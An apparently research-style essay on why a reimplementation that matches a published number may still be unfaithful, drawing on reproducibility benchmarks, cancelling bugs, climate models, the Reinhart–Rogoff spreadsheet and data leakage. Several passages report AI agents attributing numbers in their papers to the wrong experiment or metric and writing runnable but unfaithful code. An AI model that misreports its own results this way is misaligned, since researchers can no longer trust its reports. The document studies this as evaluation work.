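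There can also be a limit to how much matches raise the probability. If half of all unfaithful programs contain only errors too small to push any of the paper's numbers out of tolerance, those programs will match everything, however many numbers the grader adds. The combined likelihood ratio then can't exceed 2, so a prior probability of 50% can't rise above 67%.

For SharpZO, all eleven accuracies depend on the same pruning rule and the same search. The paper also reports their average, but this adds no evidence once all eleven match, because it is calculated from them. A number that measures something else would add more. Yang and colleagues timed how long several methods took to reach a fixed accuracy on EuroSAT. SharpZO took 12.7 minutes, BlackVIP 201.5 and ZIP 251.4. A reproduction on different hardware is unlikely to match 12.7 minutes closely, but it should still show that SharpZO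 is much faster than BlackVIP and ZIP.

Matching memory use to within 5% does not always rule out backpropagation, even though backpropagation takes extra memory. On EuroSAT, SharpZO used 2,075.2 megabytes and CraFT, which uses backpropagation, used 2,178.8, just under 5% more. Checking accuracy as well is still useful, because CraFT does not match SharpZO's accuracy.

### Risky predictions and severe tests

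Philosophers and psychologists have worked on the same problem for scientific theories, asking how much credit a theory deserves when its prediction comes true.

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that a successful prediction supports a theory more when the prediction was riskier. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) imagines a theory of climate that predicts rain at some point in April. Rain that month would be little reason to believe the theory, but a theory that correctly predicted which days it would rain, and how much, would deserve serious attention. A match on Food101 is similarly weak evidence that an implementation is faithful. A match on EuroSAT is riskier, because untuned CLIP and the rival forward-only methods all miss, but a program with most of SharpZO's parts in place was still very likely to match.

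Meehl's earlier paper, *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), is about predictions of direction, such as one group scoring higher than another. Two groups are almost never exactly equal, so a precise enough measurement will find some difference, and a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time. The 21 RECLAIM targets that require an agent to beat a baseline are predictions of this kind. If a bug stops the new component from doing anything, the two results differ only by chance, and the new method will still beat the baseline about half the time. If faithful implementations beat it 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and beating the baseline raises the probability that an implementation is faithful from 50% to 62%.

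Salunkhe and colleagues had a good reason not to apply the 5% tolerance to these targets. A result within 5% of the published one could still be worse than the baseline. Requiring the method to beat the baseline fixes that, but requiring a larger margin would make the test stricter.

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler made a related complaint about psychological models in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000). Psychologists often supported a model by adjusting its free parameters until it fitted the data closely. Roberts and Pashler argued that readers can't judge such a fit without also knowing which results the model could not have fitted, whether any of those results were likely, and how variable the data are.

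In a reimplementation, the free parameters are whatever the paper leaves open and the agent can adjust. The published comparisons on EuroSAT partly show what other results were likely, and a sensible rival would probably have scored in the low seventies. Readers don't know how much the accuracy varies, or how far an agent could move a wrong program's accuracy by adjusting its settings. The match alone is therefore not very persuasive by Roberts and Pashler's standard.

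The philosopher Deborah Mayo argued in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have turned out worse had the claim been false. She applies this to one possible error at a time. The EuroSAT target is a severe test for whether the program failed to train the prompt, because a program with that error would score about 48%, but it hardly tests whether the program used the wrong pruning rule.

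Mayo does not think scientists should aim to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and the SharpZO example gives some support to that view. A single false match rate is an average over every mistake an agent might make, weighted by how often agents make it. A rate of 60% could mean that 60 of every 100 faulty programs have small errors and always match, while the other 40 have large errors and never do. Nobody has a list of these mistakes and their frequencies, so it is easier, and often more useful, to name a particular mistake and work out whether it would have changed the number. Under Bayes' rule, a match is evidence against that mistake only if the mistake would have made a match less likely.

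### When wrong methods rarely land close

People who rely on matching can reply that classification accuracy is unusually easy for a wrong program to match. In some fields, a small mistake changes the result by a factor of ten or a hundred. One RECLAIM target is a mean squared error of 1.259 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose wrong programs give mean squared errors spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a thousandfold range. A 5% tolerance then covers only about 1.4% of that range. The likelihood ratio is about 55, and a match raises the probability that the implementation is faithful from 50% to 98%.

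The same tolerance is a much weaker test when the published score is close to the maximum. Another RECLAIM target is a success rate of 98.6%, for which the accepted range starts at 93.7% and ends above 100%, so any method that nearly solves the task will match.

There is also some evidence that agents' mistakes tend to be large. Only 13 of the 132 runs in the Reimplement tier reproduced their targets, so wrong programs can't have matched very often there. If most wrong programs miss by a wide margin, even a loose tolerance gives a high likelihood ratio.

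This reply is right about the average mistake, but the average includes runs that crashed, never started, or used the wrong data. A grader can usually rule these out from the logs before looking at the number. The wrong programs that pass these checks run properly and do most of what the paper describes, so they match more often than wrong programs in general. After these checks, a match is strong evidence only if small errors would also have changed the result. Small errors may well change the mean squared error, but the published variants suggest that they wouldn't change SharpZO's accuracy on EuroSAT.

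### Estimating chance matches with decoys

The false match rate can be measured. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues measured one in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) for the related problem of checking whether the numbers in papers written by AI agents come from the agents' own experiments. They used 135 papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to fifteen scientific papers and handed in all their files. The obvious check is to search an agent's files for each number in its paper.

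To find out how often that search succeeds by chance, Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for decoys, which are copies of a reported number with the last digits changed. If the paper reports 0.4583, one decoy is 0.4590. Agents save so many numbers that 88% of the decoys matched some value in the files.

Their checker therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the value in the file. It scores each possible source by the words they share, and certifies the number only if the best score reaches a fixed minimum and exceeds those of ten decoys. A reported entropy of 0.8749 passed because a results file had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". A reported result of 0.1000 failed. It matched 24 values in the files, but the one with the highest score was a configuration setting. With these rules, the checker certified only 1.3% of a separate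 set of decoys.

Two members of the team labelled a sample of the numbers by hand without seeing the checker's verdicts. Of 211 reported results, 158 (75%) came from the source the paper described. The share was 76% among numbers that appeared anywhere in the files, so finding a value there was almost no evidence that it came from the described source. Among the 85 numbers the checker certified, the share was 92%. The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers, so these shares don't describe the papers as a whole, but the two checks still differ clearly.

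The other 53 numbers lacked the support that the paper claimed. Six were missing from the files, and the other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. After correcting for the sampling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share of such misattributed numbers at 81%. One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

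A language model that saw the same evidence as the human labellers accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. But most of the numbers the checker didn't certify were properly supported, so a failure to certify is weak evidence that a number is wrong.

The decoys and the comparison of words catch different errors. Without the decoys, the checker would have certified 18.9% of the made-up values, but adding them did not improve its precision on the hand-labelled numbers, where the usual problem was a real value in the wrong place. A grader of reimplementations has the same two problems. Shifting the target number shows how easily an arbitrary value would match, but not how often a nearly correct program would. Measuring that requires decoy programs with known mistakes, like the versions of SharpZO with the wrong pruning rule.

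## Can a wrong implementation give the right number because its errors cancel?

Yes, a wrong implementation can give the right number if one mistake raises the score by about as much as another lowers it. A decoy program with one known mistake shows how far that mistake moves the result, but real programs often contain several.

A wrong implementation can give the right number because a summary metric leaves out nearly everything the program did. A classifier tested on 1,000 pictures makes 1,000 decisions, and accuracy is only the fraction that are correct. Two classifiers that both score 90% might make the same 100 mistakes, or might have no mistakes in common and disagree about 200 pictures. Many different training procedures could produce the same accuracy.

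### A constructed example

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 90.0% on a test set of 1,000 pictures. The researchers used data augmentation, training the network on both the original pictures and altered copies, such as mirror images. During training they saved 30 checkpoints, or versions of the network, and they used a separate set of pictures to choose which one to test.

An agent reimplements the method and makes two errors. It leaves out the augmentation, which lowers the accuracy by 2.0 points to 88.0%. It also chooses the checkpoint that does best on the test set, which adds 2.1 points. The agent reports 90.1%, which is 0.1 points above the target.

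These figures are invented, but a gain of 2.1 points is possible with a small test set. A network that classifies 88% of all such pictures correctly will score slightly above or below 88% on a sample of 1,000. The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.03 points. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would on average be about 2.04 standard errors, or 2.1 points, above 88%. Real checkpoints from one run share many mistakes, so luck alone would add less, but some checkpoints are also better than others, which can add to the gain.

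Measuring accuracy on new pictures that played no part in choosing the checkpoint would expose the problem. The faithful program would score about 90% and the agent's about 88%. With 10,000 new pictures, the standard error is only about 0.3 points.

Narrowing the tolerance would not help. With a tolerance of 5%, a program with either error alone would match the published number. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a program that only lacks augmentation misses at 88.0%, and one that only chooses the wrong checkpoint misses at 92.1%, but a program with both errors still matches. An agent that fixed one of the two errors would see its result stop matching, and might decide that the fix was a mistake.

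Cancellation by chance need not be rare. Suppose each error independently shifts the result by anything from −5 to +5 points, with every value equally likely. Then 20% of programs with one error and 19% of programs with two would match the published number to within one point. In about three quarters of the two-error matches, each error alone would have caused a miss.

That calculation assumes that errors raise the score as often as they lower it. Most programming mistakes probably lower it, and they can be cancelled only by something that raises it, such as choosing a checkpoint on the test set, training for longer than the authors did, or letting test images into the training data.

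### When the network adapts to the fault

Some errors barely change the number even without a second error to offset them, because training adjusts a network to whatever the program does, including its mistakes. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* gives the example of a programmer who mirrors training pictures from left to right but forgets to change the labels to match. The network can still work well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored pictures and treat them differently.

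Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay*, examined six widely used open-source implementations of the Conformer, a type of network for recognising and translating speech, and found errors of this kind in all of them. Each had at least one of three bugs involving padding, the filler that a program adds to short recordings so that it can process them in a batch with longer ones. Padding should not affect the result, but the bugs let it alter the calculations for the real speech.

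Papi and colleagues wrote a correct version, then put the bugs back and compared the results. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation resembles a human one. When the programs processed one recording at a time, the correct code scored 24.67 from English to German, and the code with all three bugs scored 24.68. The buggy version used faster, less precise arithmetic. With the same arithmetic, the correct code scored 24.84, only 0.16 points higher than the buggy code.

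On English-to-Spanish translation, the three bugs lowered the score from 30.34 to 28.57, a drop of 5.8%. With a 5% tolerance, the buggy program would therefore fail against the Spanish result but pass against the German one.

Changing the batch size, the number of recordings processed together, exposes the bugs much more clearly. The batch size at test time shouldn't affect the results, so papers usually don't report it. In speech recognition, the correct code had a word error rate of 10.52% at every batch size. The buggy code's rate was 11.32% with one recording at a time, 14.25% with ten, and 54.56% with a hundred.

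Papi and colleagues also found a case where a legitimate part of a method compensates for bugs. CTC compression shortens the sequences inside the network, which leaves less padding to cause errors. In the correct code, it changed the error rate only from 10.52% to 10.64%. In the buggy code with a batch size of 100, it cut the error rate from 54.56% to 10.81%. Someone reproducing the compressed version could therefore have all three bugs and still get an error rate within 0.2 points of the correct one. A researcher who tested compression on the buggy code would also wrongly conclude that it greatly improves speech recognition.

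### Coincidental correctness

Software engineers call this problem coincidental correctness. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a program producing the correct output even though it executed a fault. The term covers errors that cancel each other as well as errors whose effects disappear on their own.

A fault causes a visible failure only if the program reaches the faulty code, the code produces a wrong value, and that value affects the output. The correctness is "weak" if the program reaches the fault but no wrong value results, and "strong" if a wrong value results but never affects the output.

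One of their examples of the weak form is a function that should return the middle of three numbers, x, y and z, but has a line that returns y where it should return x. Given 2, 1 and 3, the function wrongly returns 1. Given 3, 3 and 5, it executes the same faulty line but returns the right answer because x and y are equal.

The strong form occurs when later steps lose information. If a step turns five possible values into two, several wrong values can give the same result as the right one. A classifier loses information this way when it reduces a list of scores to a single category, and averaging the results into an accuracy loses more.

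Masri, a member of the team, had earlier counted such cases in 148 versions of ten Java programs with planted faults. Of 19,873 tests, 15.7% were coincidentally correct in the strong sense and 56.4% in the weak sense. Abou Assi and colleagues then studied 395 real bugs in six Java libraries, adding code at each bug to detect whether a test reached it and whether a wrong value resulted. They counted 930 failing tests and 35,466 strong cases, so when a bug produced a wrong value, the test still passed 97% of the time. The figure is about 88% without the one library that accounts for most of these cases.

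These percentages don't carry over to reimplementations, because many of the tests that passed probably didn't check the behaviour the bug affected. The finding about where errors disappear is more useful. Coincidental correctness was more common in tests that ran more of the program. In a smaller experiment on two other programs, the wrong values always disappeared after the faulty function finished, so a test of that function alone could have caught them. A benchmark score is computed at the end of a whole training and testing run, so an error has many chances to disappear first.

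### Bugs and undocumented details in reinforcement learning

Some early evidence of these problems in machine learning came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. When OpenAI (2017) announced Baselines, a library of reimplemented algorithms, it reported that six of ten popular reimplementations by other people had subtle bugs. Some bugs made the program ignore part of its training signal, and the serious ones made it report scores higher than the true result. OpenAI didn't report how many of the six had matched published scores.

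OpenAI also found a bug in its own version of DQN, an algorithm that learns to play video games from pictures of the screen. The program used the wrong weight for green when converting the pictures to greyscale, which made the fish disappear in the submarine game Seaquest. OpenAI noticed the bug because the program played badly, so checking the score worked in this case. The same bug might have gone unnoticed in a game where nothing important was green.

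OpenAI tuned the program's settings after it worked, and recommended fixing bugs before tuning because a researcher who tunes a buggy program will probably choose settings that make up for the faults. Tuning can therefore produce compensating errors unintentionally. OpenAI found most of the bugs by reading the code repeatedly, and noted that even experienced researchers underestimate how many readings it takes.

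Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* how much a score can depend on details outside the named algorithm. They compared TRPO and PPO, two algorithms designed to keep a program's behaviour from changing too much in a single update. TRPO limits the change explicitly, while PPO uses a simpler mechanism called clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. Researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better results.

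Engstrom and colleagues found nine extra techniques in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards and gradually reduced the size of the training steps. The researchers added these techniques to TRPO and removed them from PPO to separate their effects from those of the algorithm. The table shows the average rewards on three tasks with simulated walking or hopping robots, with at least 80 agents trained for each average.

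| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra techniques | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra techniques | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, with retuned extra techniques | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extra techniques usually mattered more than the choice of algorithm. TRPO did slightly better than PPO on Walker2d without them, and clearly better on Humanoid with them.

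The last row shows how grading a reimplementation of PPO by its score could go wrong. OpenAI's published score for PPO on Hopper was 2,316, so a 5% tolerance would accept anything from about 2,200 to 2,432. The version without clipping would fall in that range, but the full version would not. On Walker2d, where OpenAI's score was 3,424, the full version would match and the one without clipping would not.

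It isn't clear that errors cancel here. Engstrom and colleagues retuned the settings and extra techniques for the version without clipping. Better settings may have made up for the lack of clipping, or clipping may never have mattered much, and we can't tell which from the rewards alone.

They therefore also measured how much the program's behaviour changed with each update on Humanoid, which can't be seen from the final reward. With the extra techniques, the changes in PPO grew until about halfway through training and then shrank, but without them the changes kept growing. In both versions, some action probabilities changed by more than the limit that clipping is supposed to enforce.

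In *On The Mistaken Assumption Of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao, Cao and colleagues (2025) criticised studies for still assuming that different implementations of the same algorithm, such as DQN or PPO, behave consistently.

### Climate models that were right for different reasons

The clearest case of errors cancelling comes from climate science. How much a climate model warms depends largely on its forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre) and its sensitivity (the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles). Greenhouse gases increase forcing, while aerosols, fine particles such as sulphates, mostly reduce it.

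Kiehl compared climate models in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (2007). Total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two between models, and models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold.

A rough calculation shows how such models can agree about the past:

Warming so far = sensitivity × (forcing − ocean heat uptake) ÷ 3.7

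Here 3.7 is the approximate forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (Knutti, 2008) used 0.7 watts per square metre for the ocean's heat uptake and 0.7°C for the observed warming. A model with a sensitivity of 2°C and a forcing of 2.0 gives 0.7°C, and so does a model with a sensitivity of 4°C and a forcing of 1.35. Both match the observed warming, but they differ by 2°C on the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide.

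Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that agreement with observations can never verify a model of a natural system. Such models always rely on extra assumptions, for instance about conditions in places nobody has measured. Different combinations of assumptions can produce the same output, and errors in two assumptions may cancel. They added that often "there is no way to know that this cancellation has occurred".

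Oreskes and colleagues also made a logical point with an everyday example. If someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper," and you then find that person at home revising, you can't conclude that it is raining. Similarly, a model's fit to the data doesn't prove that the model is correct, even though a correct model would fit. They accepted that agreement makes a model more probable, especially if the observations are numerous and varied.

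Their argument applies less strongly to reimplementations. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that an algorithm in a computer program may be verifiable, because it is a closed mathematical system. A person can read a reimplementation and test its parts separately, whereas nobody can isolate the climate's parts to compare them with a model's. Cancelling errors in code can therefore be found, but not by comparing only the final numbers.

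Responding to the worry about compensation in climate models, Knutti agreed that models produced similar warming for different reasons, and that this was unlikely to be chance. In a newer set of models, he found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing. He thought modellers had plausibly made choices with the observed warming in mind. But he considered this a problem only for people who treated the match as an independent test, because he saw the observed warming as one of the constraints for building a model. In his simulations with a simpler model, removing the correlation had little effect on the range of long-term warming.

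Researchers compared patterns of warming across regions and over time, so the case for human-caused warming also didn't depend on matching the global average. According to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, these studies scale each pattern up or down to fit the observations. An error in the size of a model's forcing or sensitivity should therefore not affect whether researchers detect a human influence, if the large-scale pattern is right.

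The next decade's models still showed compensation. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (2021) compares 30 models from a generation whose sensitivities ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Models in which clouds amplified warming more strongly also tended to have stronger cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds. The two effects offset each other during the twentieth century, so models with high and low sensitivity could both reproduce the global average temperature.

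The difference in warming between the hemispheres, which a global average doesn't show, helped to tell the models apart. Most of the aerosols were in the Northern Hemisphere, so models with strong aerosol cooling warmed the north too little compared with the south. The observed difference fitted the low-sensitivity models better.

Two such effects can offset each other without deliberate tuning. Knutti suggested that both might depend on how a model represents clouds and rain, in which case changing one setting would change both. A programmer's errors can be linked in a similar way. For example, if a program scales its inputs wrongly, the step size that works best for it may be wrong for the original method.

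### How often this happens in agents' reproductions

Nobody has measured how often errors cancel in agents' reproductions. Salunkhe and colleagues classified how runs failed, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether reported numbers came from the right experiment, but neither team looked for opposing errors in programs whose results matched the published numbers.

Two papers suggest that agents write code in which errors could cancel. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics reproductions, describes agents that understood a paper's method well but made decisive mistakes when implementing it. Several kinds of failure often occurred in the same task. *ReproAgent* (2026), which proposes a system for writing code from papers, lists "runnable but unfaithful code" as a recurring problem. Such code might replace the paper's algorithm with a generic training loop, or change a term in the loss,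 and still produce plausible results.

Researchers could measure how often errors cancel by checking reimplementations that matched the published number for every departure from the paper. They would then correct the departures one at a time, running the program several times at each step to rule out random variation. If correcting one error turned a match into a miss, and correcting the rest restored the match, the errors had been cancelling. Researchers could also plant known faults, alone and in pairs, to see which combinations cancel.

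Finding the departures would be hard to automate. In *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), the best language models found only 46.7% of known real mismatches between papers and code. The sample would also have to be larger than RECLAIM's, which has 13 confirmed matches in its Reimplement tier. If errors cancelled in one match out of ten, a perfect audit of 13 matches would still find no such case about a quarter of the time.

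## What if the published number is itself wrong?

A published number can be wrong because the original program contains an error that the paper doesn't mention. A reimplementation that correctly follows the paper's text will then miss the number, and one that matches it has probably repeated the error. This problem came up with one of the most influential economics papers of the 2010s.

### Growth and debt

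In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They sorted the data into four groups by the ratio of a country's public debt to its GDP (the value of everything it produces in a year). Average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% a year in the three lower-debt groups, but −0.1% when debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians cited this result to argue for cutting public debt.

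Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, could not reproduce the result from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had put online, because the files didn't show which series, years and methods they had used. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent them the working spreadsheet. With it, Herndon and colleagues came very close to the published figures, and they traced the −0.1% to four causes:

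- Missing rows: a formula averaged lines 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet instead of lines 30 to 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- Missing years: Reinhart and Rogoff left out the first years after the war for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without saying so. New Zealand had high debt from 1946 to 1949, and its economy grew by about 8%, 12% and 11% in three of those years and shrank by 10% in the other. Without them, its only high-debt year was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%.
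- Equal weight for each country: they averaged each country's high-debt years first, and then averaged the countries. New Zealand's one year therefore counted as much as 19 years of British data.
- A copying error: New Zealand's −7.6% became −7.9% in the summary sheet.

Seven countries remained in the high-debt group: Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In that order, their average is:

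(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) ÷ 7 = −0.07

This rounds to the published −0.1%. Herndon and colleagues also calculated the average with each of the main causes separately and in combination.

| What the calculation includes | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All the data, with equal weight for each year of each country | 2.2% |
| Missing rows only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
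| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Missing rows and missing years | 1.7% |
| Missing rows and equal weight for each country | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal weight for each country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

Here the errors made each other worse. Leaving out the good years reduced New Zealand's record to one terrible year, and weighting the countries equally made that year count for a seventh of the result.

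Suppose an agent had to reproduce the −0.1% from the paper's text and complete data. The text didn't mention the missing years or the faulty formula, so a careful agent would get 2.2%, or 1.9% if it weighted the countries equally, and neither result would match. A 5% tolerance is too strict for a target this close to zero, because it allows a difference of only 0.005 percentage points. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses a rule better suited to small numbers, which also accepts anything within half a unit of the last printed decimal. That rule would accept results from −0.15% to −0.05%, and the agent would have to repeat even the copying error to get one.

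The other groups would have been poor targets for a different reason. For countries with debt up to 30% of GDP, the average is 4.2% with the correct calculation and 4.1% with all the errors, so both programs would match the published 4.1%. For debt between 60% and 90%, Reinhart and Rogoff published 2.8% in a table and about 3.4% in a chart, and the spreadsheet with all its errors gives 3.4%.

Not everything on the list is a mistake. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the faulty formula but defended their weighting. Herndon and colleagues accepted that the weighting could be justified, since consecutive years in one country tend to be alike and 19 of them may not need to count 19 times as much as one. They objected that Reinhart and Rogoff had never made that argument. The correct figure is open to some dispute, but with complete data it is about 2% under either weighting.

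### How wrong targets change the odds

An earlier example assumed that the published number was right, and 80% of faithful implementations and 5% of unfaithful ones matched it, for a likelihood ratio of 16. Suppose that one published number in five is wrong, and that "faithful" means faithful to the paper's text. When the number is wrong, perhaps 5% of faithful implementations match it by luck. Unfaithful ones might match it 20% of the time, because some contain the same mistake as the original.

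Across all targets, the match rates are then:

Faithful: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 5% = 65%

Unfaithful: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

The likelihood ratio for a match falls from 16 to about 8. If half of the programs are faithful to begin with, a match raises the probability of faithfulness to 89%, compared with 94% when every target is right. The effect on misses is larger. A miss lowers the probability only to 28%, compared with 17% when every target is right, because some faithful programs miss when the target is wrong.

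When the published number is wrong, a match lowers the probability that the reproduction is faithful from 50% to 20%. But a grader usually doesn't know which published numbers are wrong.

These rates are invented, and the 20% depends on how easily a second programmer would make the same mistake. A second programmer is unlikely to leave out the same five rows of a spreadsheet by accident, but other mistakes are common enough for two people to make them independently.

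### Data leakage

Data leakage is a common mistake in machine learning. It gives a model information it wouldn't have when making real predictions, so the model's test score is usually too high.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage. In one study, researchers predicted which patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it. Other types are harder to notice. If researchers fill in missing values using the whole dataset before they split it, the training data contain traces of the test data. Choosing the most useful variables before the split can have the same effect.

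Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their latest list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that the true number is far higher, because people who search systematically for leakage often find it in most of the papers they check. One review of machine-learning studies in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

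Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex models, such as random forests, predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found leakage in all four papers that made this comparison. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

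An agent that reimplemented one of these papers without the leak would probably have scored below the published number, and a grader would have recorded a failure. Checking only the pattern of results wouldn't have helped, because the pattern also came from the leak. A program that repeated the leak could have matched both the scores and the ranking of the models. Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found any of these errors by reading the papers, so an agent working from the text would have had no warning.

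### Errors in the scoring program

Sometimes a published number is wrong because of an error in the scoring program, not in the model. ROUGE, a common measure for automatic summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Programs that calculate ROUGE can differ. Some, for example, first reduce words to their stems, so that "runs" and "run" count as the same word.

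Suppose the human summary is "the dog runs" and the automatic one is "the dogs run". Without stemming, the two share one word out of three, for a score of 33%. With stemming, they share all three, for a score of 100%. Stemming changes the score less on real summaries, which are longer, but papers often report improvements of a point or less.

Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that researchers routinely left out the settings needed to recompute their scores, and that many used scoring packages with software errors. Because few papers named their package, it was nearly impossible to tell the correct scores from the incorrect ones.

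If a paper scored its summaries with a faulty package, a perfect reimplementation of its summarisation model can miss the published number when the agent scores it with a correct one. Another agent might match the number simply by installing the same faulty package. If the package is known, the agent can score its summaries twice, with the paper's package to check whether its model behaves like the original and with a correct package to measure how good the summaries are.

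### How often the text and the code differ

In the cases so far, researchers traced a wrong number to a specific error. More often, the paper describes one method and the code carries out another, and it isn't obvious that either is wrong.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected mismatches between papers and their code for SciCoQA, the test of language models from the previous section. They count a mismatch as a discrepancy only if it meaningfully changes the scientific method. The code might do something different from the text, include an important step that the text leaves out, or lack a step that the text describes. They exclude ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change to the paper's values, and routine details such as a small term that prevents division by zero.

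One example involves FiLM, a technique for adjusting the signals inside a network. According to the paper, the network calculates two values, σ and μ, and changes a signal f to σ × f + μ. The code first passes both values through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. For a signal of 2, with σ = 3 and μ = −1, the paper's formula gives 5. In the code, σ becomes 0.95 and μ becomes 0.27, so the result is about 2.2. Unlike the paper's formula, which can amplify a signal or reverse its sign, the code can only scale it down and add a small positive amount.

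Someone who follows the text would build a more flexible network than the one that produced the published results. The final score might not change much, since training can adapt the rest of the network. If it does change, the program that follows the text will fail to match the published score.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych found 92 real discrepancies in 72 papers. They took 42 from complaints users had posted about published code and 50 from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. People had already reported all of these discrepancies, so they don't show how common the problem is.

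Iversen, Nasri and colleagues give a better idea of that in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, because they used a random sample. They built AuditOwl, which uses a language model to compare a paper's claims with its code, then makes a second pass to try to refute the first one's findings. They ran it on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, the conference that also supplied the papers for RECLAIM. AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of them. It reported 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, with a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium severity.

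Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings. They judged two (1.7%) to be incorrect and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. So most of the reported discrepancies are probably real, although their check can't measure how many the system missed.

Many of the 609 discrepancies concern missing code rather than wrong numbers. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced. Mismatches between the description and the code were also among the most common findings, and the system found technical bugs and serious problems with methods. An agent that reimplements a typical paper from this sample should expect the text and the code to differ somewhere.

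Finding these differences before grading a reproduction would help, but even the best language models missed more than half of the real ones in SciCoQA. They had particular trouble with steps the paper left out, which are also the hardest for a reimplementer to guess.

Newer models do much better on a related task. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests how well models find errors in studies that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025, and by July 2026 one model found 99%. The 99% figure comes from test cases with a single error each. A real mismatch between a long paper and its code may be harder to find, so the two results don't contradict each other.

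### Discrepancies in economics and finance

Leading economics journals require authors to publish their data and code, which lets others check whether the code produces the printed numbers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to check 4,452 packages of data and code from five journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, more than three quarters of the total.

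A discrepancy in an appendix is enough for a flag, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that a finding is wrong. But even a small discrepancy matters to someone grading a reproduction if it affects the target number. If the flag is right, a perfect copy of the authors' final program would still not produce that number.

A smaller study is more reassuring about the main results. Its summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reports that researchers rechecked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals and could fully reproduce more than 85% of the results. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing packages. Both findings can be true because rerunning the code repeats any errors in it.

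The study behind *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* included 5,511 new analyses with different but reasonable choices, and about 70% of the results held up. The final version also reports that more than 85% of the claims were reproducible.

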